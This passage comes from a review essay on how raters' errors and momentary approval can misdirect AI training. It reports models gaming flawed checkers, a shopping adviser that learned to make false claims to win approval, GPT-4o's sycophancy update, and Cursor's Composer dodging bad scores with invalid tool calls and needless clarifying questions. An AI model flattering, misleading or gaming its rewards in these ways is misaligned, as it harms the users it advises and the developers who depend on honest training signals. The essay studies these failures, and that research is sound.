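*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In one, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% after clean training. In the same study, a model from a different family collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30%, so the limit depends on the model as well as on the labels. Almost all the training studies in the review used models from a single family, Qwen, which makes any general threshold doubtful.

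These results support the optimist where raters are merely tired, hurried or inconsistent.

### Why random reversals are a poor stand-in for persuasion

Random reversals favor no kind of answer, while persuasion favors persuasive ones, so a model can win more approval by writing more of them.

Wu found that the damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels for which the reward model's scores for the answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% for which the scores were furthest apart left it largely intact. But these errors still weren't tied to a style that a model could learn to produce.

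In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that a model could exploit. They trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that sometimes made mistakes. Random mistakes delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. In other runs, the checker approved any answer that contained a particular word, even if the sum was wrong.

The drop in accuracy depended on which word the checker rewarded. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". Rewarding "Certainly" did limited harm because answers that opened with it usually went on to work through the sum properly. With "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary result.

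Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the rewarded pattern appears at the start of training and by its conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing the pattern score above or below average under a perfect checker. Common patterns that go with bad answers cause collapse, while common patterns that go with good answers usually cause a plateau. Rare patterns that go with bad answers tend to die out.

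This makes the worry about answer B more specific. If answers with a dozen precise figures are usually well researched, rewarding figures may only slow the model's improvement. But if the figures mostly hide weak reasoning, and the model already uses them often, rewarding them could make the model worse.

The checker's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict the result. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one with a checker that accepted them only on one side of it. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because its errors kept pushing them in the same direction. Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm. Even a checker that initially rejected nearly every correct answer for being in English only delayed learning, because the models found ways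 around it.

Unlike these magic words, a persuasive style sways only some raters. Gupta and Joshi report that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In the rent example, too, answer B had to sway about 65% of raters to win most of the labels. The arithmetic experiments therefore show how badly a reliable error can misdirect training, but they can't show whether human raters err reliably enough for this to happen.

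Plesner and colleagues also tested more natural errors by replacing the exact program checks with a small language model that predicted whether each test would pass. This judge recognized over 90% of passing results but also approved too many failing ones. The trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's ratings kept rising. With exact checks, the final score was 0.884. This was a single run, and the researchers caution that it doesn't show exactly how training went wrong. But the loss in score was far larger than the one from reversing 30% of groups at random.

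Mixing in reliable grades can repair some of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for one training step in ten, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. The collapsing runs needed it for every second step. Even then, the rewarded words usually remained common, but the model learned to combine them with correct work. Mixing careful expert labels with ordinary ones might similarly produce answers that are both persuasive and sound, but nobody has tested this with human raters.

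### The verdict on claim (a)

The evidence supports claim (a) well as an account of how wrong labels arise, but less well as a prediction about ordinary training. Evaluators approve more wrong answers when those answers are convincing, and in one setup they probably approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. Errors that favor one kind of output can also misdirect training at rates where random errors would have little effect. But these findings come from separate experiments. No study has trained a model on grades from evaluators who had been swayed and measured whether the model got worse.

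None of these studies asked the evaluators again weeks later, so they show that people can be wrong while grading but not that the influence was short-lived. Wu says the study's design couldn't address whether people's preferences drift over repeated rounds of deployment.

Some of the evaluators may not have been persuaded in the sense that the survey experiments measure. A reader who runs out of time before finding the relevant sentence hasn't acquired a belief that will fade over the next month. She might well make the same mistake if she saw the same passage and argument again with another three-minute limit. To correct it, she needs more time, better evidence or knowledge of how things turned out.

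## Experiments that ask again: ratings after outcomes are known or claims are corrected

If answer B swayed an evaluator while she was reading, the developer can ask her again after the effect has worn off, or after she has seen what happened to rents, and use the new label to replace or check the first. Asking again is the strongest argument for optimism because it lets training benefit from the evaluator's recovery.

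Between judgments, time passes and the evaluator may learn something new. The argument from fading depends on time alone, but most experiments that ask people again also give them new information, often within minutes.

### A shopping adviser trained in two ways

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers in an imaginary shop. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, without seeing their features. She has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and would like to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has the full list of their features. After talking to it, she buys a product or leaves.

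The researchers scored each outcome by its "true utility" to the customer. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

They trained one adviser on labels given right after the customer's decision, and the other on labels given after a simulated outcome showed whether the purchase met the requirement. A language model, Llama 3.1, supplied both sets of labels by playing a customer who had visited two shops and preferred one. Each training set had 10,000 such comparisons.

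The adviser trained on immediate labels learned to make false claims. In one example, the cheapest television cost $1,010 and the list didn't give its resolution. The adviser said it was 8K, and the simulated customer bought it. The adviser trained on hindsight labels recommended a $1,438 set, the cheapest one listed as 8K. In one version of the experiment, training on immediate labels raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight labels, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

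Liang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a conversation's foresight value with its hindsight value. The foresight value is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is how well they turn out on average, according to a model of the world that wasn't given the conversation. An adviser can raise the foresight value just by convincing her that the television is 8K. This doesn't raise the hindsight value, because her belief doesn't change the television, and it may lower it if she acts on that belief and buys the wrong one.

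The world model can be wrong too, but its errors don't depend on what the adviser said, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the adviser's own smaller and less accurate one, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. In practice, a hindsight label isn't fully independent of what the adviser said, because the judge who gives it has also read the conversation and might still give a charming adviser some credit for a disappointing purchase.

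Hindsight must also extend far enough to include the consequences that matter. The paper proves a bound for evaluators whose choices follow a logistic formula such as the Bradley–Terry model. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, feedback given after N steps misses at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.9, that limit is 90% with no hindsight, 31% after ten steps and 4% after thirty. A customer can check a television's resolution on the first evening, but the effects of a rent cap may take years to appear.

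### The same test with human customers

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one adviser or the other. Participants chose questions from a menu, read prepared replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Measure | Adviser trained on immediate labels | Adviser trained on hindsight labels |
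|---|---|---|
| Rating given at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating given in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

*Human study by Liang and colleagues.*

The advisers' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which is well within chance with about 100 people per adviser. Their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, in favor of the adviser that had served people better. Later ratings can therefore reveal a serious error that immediate ratings miss.

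The study gives weaker evidence on whether immediate human labels would have produced the misleading adviser. People initially rated the two advisers about equally, so their ratings wouldn't have penalized the false claims, but wouldn't clearly have rewarded them either. The simulated judges did reward them. Liang and colleagues compared those judges with people in ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority of 30 people every time. That is reassuring, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true match rate of about 70%, and a majority vote doesn't show how often individuals disagreed.

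### Whether waiting would have been enough

The median participant finished the study in just under five minutes, so persuasion had no time to fade. The ratings fell because buyers found out they had bought the wrong thing. The averages in the table also include people who bought nothing, who received no new information before rating again. If their ratings barely moved, the buyers' ratings must have fallen by more than the average of 1.09 points.

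The study therefore doesn't show that waiting alone would correct a label. A customer who left the television in its box for a month might still have been happy with the adviser.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides better evidence on the effect of learning the correct answers. In one of its experiments, participants had five conversations with an AI adviser that was either right in all of the first four or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. Among people who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those whose adviser had been right followed it, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had been wrong. Among people who hadn't seen the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience alone didn't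 protect people from a bad adviser, but the conversations all took place in one session, so the experiment didn't test whether waiting for weeks would help.

In another of the experiments, people who received no feedback followed the always-wrong adviser about as often as the always-right one (89% and 90%). But when asked afterward how often the adviser had been incorrect, they rated the always-wrong one 4.0 on a seven-point scale and the always-right one 3.0, so they had noticed some difference even though it didn't change what they did. A developer who questions raters a second time might learn more by asking how often a model was wrong than by recording whether they accepted its answers.

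### Conspiracy theories and a corrective conversation

The most thorough study of correction deliberately used a model to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to an AI that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

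In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The misled participants also rated the AI higher. They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 in the other group, and 4.11 out of 5 for the strength of its arguments, compared with 3.84. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. The standard GPT-4o produced a similar pattern in the second experiment.

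Training on those ratings would have favored the AI that misled people. But the ratings may partly reflect agreement, because people had chosen theories they half believed, and the misleading AI supported their suspicions while the other challenged them. The paper is also inconsistent about the overall pattern. According to its abstract and discussion, misled people rated the AI higher. But in an analysis that pooled all four experiments and included only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the AI that argued against conspiracies was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher.

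Afterward, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have given them false information. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the transcript of the first conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control behavior, rose to 99% after the misleading conversation, and fell to 10% after the correction.

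A developer can therefore record a favorable rating that rests on an easily corrected belief. Costello and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the first AI again after the correction. Based on the shopping study, those ratings would likely have dropped too, but a developer would have had to collect new ratings to see the drop.

The correction also left participants more skeptical than they had been at the start, so the second AI probably did some persuading of its own. The last measurement came right after the correction, so it is unknown how much of that change would remain a month later.

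The correction also relied on a model that could identify the false claims. A developer with such a model could show raters which of the dozen figures in answer B are wrong before they give their first label. Preventing false claims also helped. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments in the third experiment, conspiracy belief rose by 4.6 points instead of about 12.

### Labels collected again after a few days

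Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI answers again after a real delay. Studies of people making decisions with AI also rarely tell participants how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 such studies, of which only six did so.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalized chatbot answers, ten raters judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their original choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They repeated their choice in 74% of the pairs where they had originally called one answer much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better.

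Ignoring ties, suppose a rater picks her usual favorite 80% of the time, independently in each session. She will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. So the result fits raters who go against their usual preference in about one label in five. Training can tolerate these departures if they are random. We can't tell from the agreement rate whether the later labels were any better. To find out whether persuasion had faded, researchers would have to check whether more raters switched away from the persuasive answer than toward it.

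*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether ratings rose or fell, though it used separate ratings rather than comparisons. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations over two weeks. When they opened an email that seemed related to an earlier conversation, the extension prompted them to rate that conversation again. They re-rated 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 cases, falling in 20.

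One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described. A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. The participant confirmed this elsewhere and revised the rating.

The evidence for this encouraging pattern is thin. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for testing five kinds of rating. The daily surveys may also have changed people's attitudes, since one participant said the repeated questions made them warier of the chatbot's flattery. Participants mostly attributed their revisions to checking the answer or seeing results, not to the passing of time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't rule out hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome judge the earlier advice too harshly.

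### What a second rating costs

Asking the same person again is an old way of measuring how reliable annotators are, but *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that it takes time and money. People also drop out over long delays. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and 439 of them (37%) responded to a second survey about a year later. At that rate, a developer who wanted second ratings from 10,000 people would need to start with about 27,000. Those who return may also differ from those who don't, and by then the developer may have replaced the model they rated.

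A developer could save money by asking again about only a sample of answers. In the rent example, 62% of immediate labels wrongly favor answer B. If raters who knew what had happened to rents chose B only 5% of the time, they would need to supply about 21% of all labels to bring B's share down to half, compared with 37% for raters who had merely waited 28 days. The 5% is an assumption, but the comparison illustrates why telling raters the outcome may help more than just waiting.

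### Where asking again fails

Many questions have no outcome that a rater could learn. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late, and that a failed job application can have many causes. Historical, interpersonal and political disputes may never be settled. The rent cap is an intermediate case, because anyone can look up rents but economists may disagree about how the cap affected them. Simulating the outcome doesn't solve this problem, because a model's forecast of a rent cap's effects can itself be disputed.

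Another problem is that rereading answer B can renew its effect. The browser extension displayed the original response, and the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* saw the same pairs again. If B misleads a rater both times, her two labels will agree.

Consistency checks can't detect an error that a rater makes every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose stability over time as one test of whether a label reflects a real preference. But they warn that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if the developer meant something else. So would a rater who always mistakes precise figures for good evidence. In data they analyzed, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping inconsistent raters can therefore change what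 a model learns, but it could give more influence to raters who are consistently misled.

People may also want to stay consistent with their first answer. The raters in Wu's experiment rarely objected when a page presented the answer they had rejected as their own choice. In earlier studies that Wu cites, experimenters secretly switched people's choices between faces, which influenced their later choices, and a similar trick with political attitudes shifted voting intentions. Reminding a rater of her first label could therefore entrench it, whether or not it was right.

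Clear evidence can overcome this tendency. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers' average rating of the misleading adviser fell by more than a point, even though they had given their first rating only minutes earlier. Weaker or more ambiguous evidence, such as a small change in rents, might not change ratings as much.

### Fresh evaluators

A new rater has no earlier rating to defend and hasn't spent weeks reading the model's output. But if she reads answers A and B under the same conditions as the first rater, B can sway her just as easily. Replacing the rater helps only if the new one has something the old one lacked, such as more time, a list of checked claims or knowledge of the outcome.

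A developer could also keep the persuasive text away from her by showing her only what the user wanted, what the user did after the conversation and how it turned out. That would bring her rating close to the hindsight value in Liang and colleagues' theory. She could check whether a television is 8K, for example, without reading the sales talk. She couldn't judge whether the advice was clear or kind, however, so her rating could supplement an ordinary label but not replace it.

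Measuring outcomes separately can also show when a pleasant conversation has done no lasting good. In a four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking AI made people feel about 2.5 points more positive in the moment than the colder one. This mood benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and they found no improvement in psychological and social health at the end of the month. Someone relying on ratings taken after each conversation would have credited the model with a benefit that the later measurements didn't find.

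## Deployed chatbots: what thumbs-up data rewarded and how it was corrected

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI based the update partly on users' ratings of the model's answers, and gave those ratings too much weight. Four days after the release began, the company started withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, so this is an unusually well-documented case of ordinary users' feedback making a deployed model worse.

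### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals. Some measure whether answers are correct or safe, others whether users like them, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company now believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with people regardless of the merits.

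A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 below the frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1 above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.2. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. The real update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

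Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it has since described as wrong.

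The users' momentary approval therefore counted twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the resulting model. The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because it measured much the same thing.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

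### What caught the fault

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the new personality online. Fortune described one in which a person claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied with enthusiastic encouragement. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday it had concluded something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

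This is good evidence for the optimist. The feedback signal was wrong, but other channels exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI could still return to an earlier version. However, the correction didn't depend on anyone recovering from persuasion. Expert testers had noticed a problem before the release, public complaints began almost immediately, and as far as anyone can tell, most of the people who complained had never been persuaded.

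The fault was also easy to spot, since people remember a screenshot of a model congratulating someone on being a god. Answer B is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary good answer, and a user who believes its figures has no reason to complain.

The expert testers deserve some credit for sensing that the model was "slightly off", but this one success doesn't show how reliable they are. The warning was vague, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel the same way about updates that turn out to be fine. The company has promised to let such concerns block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers.

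The rollback returned ChatGPT to a model that users' preferences had also shaped. People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), for the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, that OpenAI had trained it on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and increased ChatGPT's daily users. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

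The rollback thus undid a sudden jump in flattery but left any effects of the earlier training in place. Schechner and colleagues report that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using "a model like 4o". People disagree about how far chatbots cause such crises, and OpenAI is among those who consider the question open.

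### Liking an answer without believing it

The episode shows that approval in the moment can misdirect training, as claim (a) predicts, but not that the model changed anyone's attitudes. Users may have just enjoyed being agreed with. The writer Tim Urban joked online that he felt like Mark Twain after the model read some of his chapters. He evidently knew the praise was excessive, but a user who knows that can still press thumbs up.

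This makes the fading of persuasion less relevant. If a rater prefers an answer because it praises her, she could like praise just as much next month. Waiting would then do little to improve her label, although learning that the praise was undeserved might improve it.

Complaints can also push developers in the wrong direction. When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then took requests for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let users choose a friendlier style. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite pleas from a small group of devoted users.

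Their complaints may have been valid, since warmth is reasonable to want from a chatbot. But some of the strongest objections came from people who had become attached to GPT-4o by using it. A developer that relies on complaints therefore hears from both people who noticed a fault and people who had come to depend on it.

### Which Claude conversations got a thumbs up

Anthropic's data on its chatbot, Claude, show a similar tendency that was not limited to a single bad update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs if Claude agrees that her colleagues are plotting against her. It might distort her value judgments if she lets Claude decide whether her partner is a bad person, or her actions if she sends a breakup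 message exactly as Claude wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

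To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs up. The table compares the flagged conversations with this average.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
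| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

*Thumbs-up rates relative to the overall rate, from Sharma and colleagues.*

The result for beliefs is the closest to the rent example. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief still tended to approve of the conversation that encouraged it. In a summary of about 50 such cases, most users kept the belief, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. Their thumbs up would have counted in the data as evidence of a good conversation.

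People whose actions the model had distorted often recognized the problem. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to the conversation to say that it hadn't sounded like something they would say. Their low ratings resemble the hindsight ratings in the shopping experiment, because these people already knew how the advice had turned out when they rated it.

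In its summary of the research, Anthropic says users like such conversations in the moment but rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on them. That somewhat overstates the evidence. The classifier counted a distorted action only if the user linked it to the AI's influence and expressed something like regret, so someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result wouldn't have counted. A group chosen partly for its regrets would be expected to give low ratings, so those ratings can't show how often people regret following Claude's advice.

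The evidence on value judgments is weaker still. When the researchers tried to check the classifier on judgments that had actually been distorted, they couldn't find a clear example, and they detected no such cases in the December sample. The low thumbs-up rate in that cell of the table may therefore come from misclassified conversations.

### How far to trust the classification

Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the disempowerment potential of the rest from "none" to "severe". On 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Opus gave exactly the same grade as a human labeler 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can matter because a conversation counted as potentially disempowering only if its grade was moderate or severe. Haiku also wrongly discarded about 12% of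 the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

If these errors were random, they would make the difference in approval look smaller than it is. But part of the classification could have made it look larger. For distorted beliefs, the classifier's instructions counted a user's failure to push back as a sign of severity, and the filter counted users' corrections of the model as a sign of healthy use. People who argue with a chatbot are presumably less likely to give it a thumbs up, so the flagged conversations would tend to have higher ratings even if nobody liked being misled.

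Timing could also explain some of the flagged group's higher thumbs-up rate. The overall rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, while conversations flagged for disempowerment potential became more common in the rated data. Flagged conversations were therefore more likely to come from months with high ratings, which could put their rate up to about four percentage points above the overall average. Differences between subject areas are a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each one.

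They acknowledge two other limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less distorting reply. Users also choose whether to rate, so those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

The researchers' grader may also have flagged some answers that weren't bad. In one of the study's invented conversations, a tired user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and has a report due at 5 p.m. asks Claude to decide what to do next. One response tells the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The grader classed the first as disempowering, but many people would call it more helpful.

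That example came from a test of Anthropic's preference model (also called a reward model). Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting more strongly didn't change the share of disempowering responses much. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. It didn't show the clear tilt found in the raw thumbs data, but it didn't correct for that tilt either.

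The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. A training loop that rewarded such conversations could have caused the rise, but so could a change in who was using Claude, what they were willing to confide, or which conversations they rated. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

### How fast the loop runs

Whether errors like these build up depends partly on how soon developers train the model on users' reactions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. According to the two-part curve fitted to the survey experiments, about a fifth of a persuasive effect would remain after ten weeks without further exposure, but many ChatGPT users don't go that long without using it.

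The coding company Cursor runs a much faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits software. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, trains on them, checks the result against a set of tests, and releases the next version. The cycle can take as little as five hours. For its smaller code-completion model, Cursor reports needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

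According to the same curve, about 99% of a persuasive exchange's effect would remain after five hours. If Composer's users could be swayed as the survey participants were, one version would still be influencing them when they judged the next. This would be close to the continuing loop that claim (b) describes, though Cursor hasn't tested whether Composer persuades anyone.

Cursor's fast loop also helps because the model trains almost entirely on reactions to its current version, so old labels don't linger as they did in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. If users learned to recognize the model's misleading habit, their new reactions could begin to correct it within hours.

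Composer learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem when monitoring showed the model making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

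Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, because people who need working software are a stricter check than a simulated test. That is plausible for code, since a programmer soon finds out if an edit doesn't run, but a user who asks about rent caps gets no comparable test of the answer. One of Cursor's measures is whether the model's edits are still in the codebase later. In an A/B test, real-time training increased that measure by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

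In a December 2025 memo that Schechner and colleagues describe, Altman told OpenAI staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top rankings such as LM Arena. OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training to stop these signals from becoming too powerful and balances them with expert review and extensive testing. The two positions are compatible, but outsiders can't tell how strongly approval in the moment now shapes the model without knowing how much weight OpenAI gives these signals.

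### Longer-term measures

Whether OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction corrects for momentary approval depends largely on what the company measures. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that, in A/B tests before the April release, users preferred a candidate the company called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

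People may return to a chatbot because its advice worked or because it flatters them, so a return visit isn't necessarily a more independent judgment than a click, even though it happens later. The studies of repeated conversations found that people can grow more attached to a warm model even as its ratings fall, and counting their visits would reward that attachment.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It said it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. The post gives no results from the new measures, so it doesn't establish whether they would have led OpenAI to reject the April update.

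Developers can also use feedback to find mistakes instead of rewarding whatever users like. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. This use of feedback is safer because a flag leads to a fact check, but it misses errors that users believe, because users don't flag them.

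Anthropic has tried a correction that doesn't depend on users noticing the problem. Its 2026 study of people seeking guidance from Claude found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic studied the situations in which Claude was most likely to flatter people and created artificial training conversations based on them. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and its behavior also improved in other areas. This approach works for faults the developer already knows how to recognize, but a search for flattery might miss answer B, which misleads the user about rents without complimenting her.
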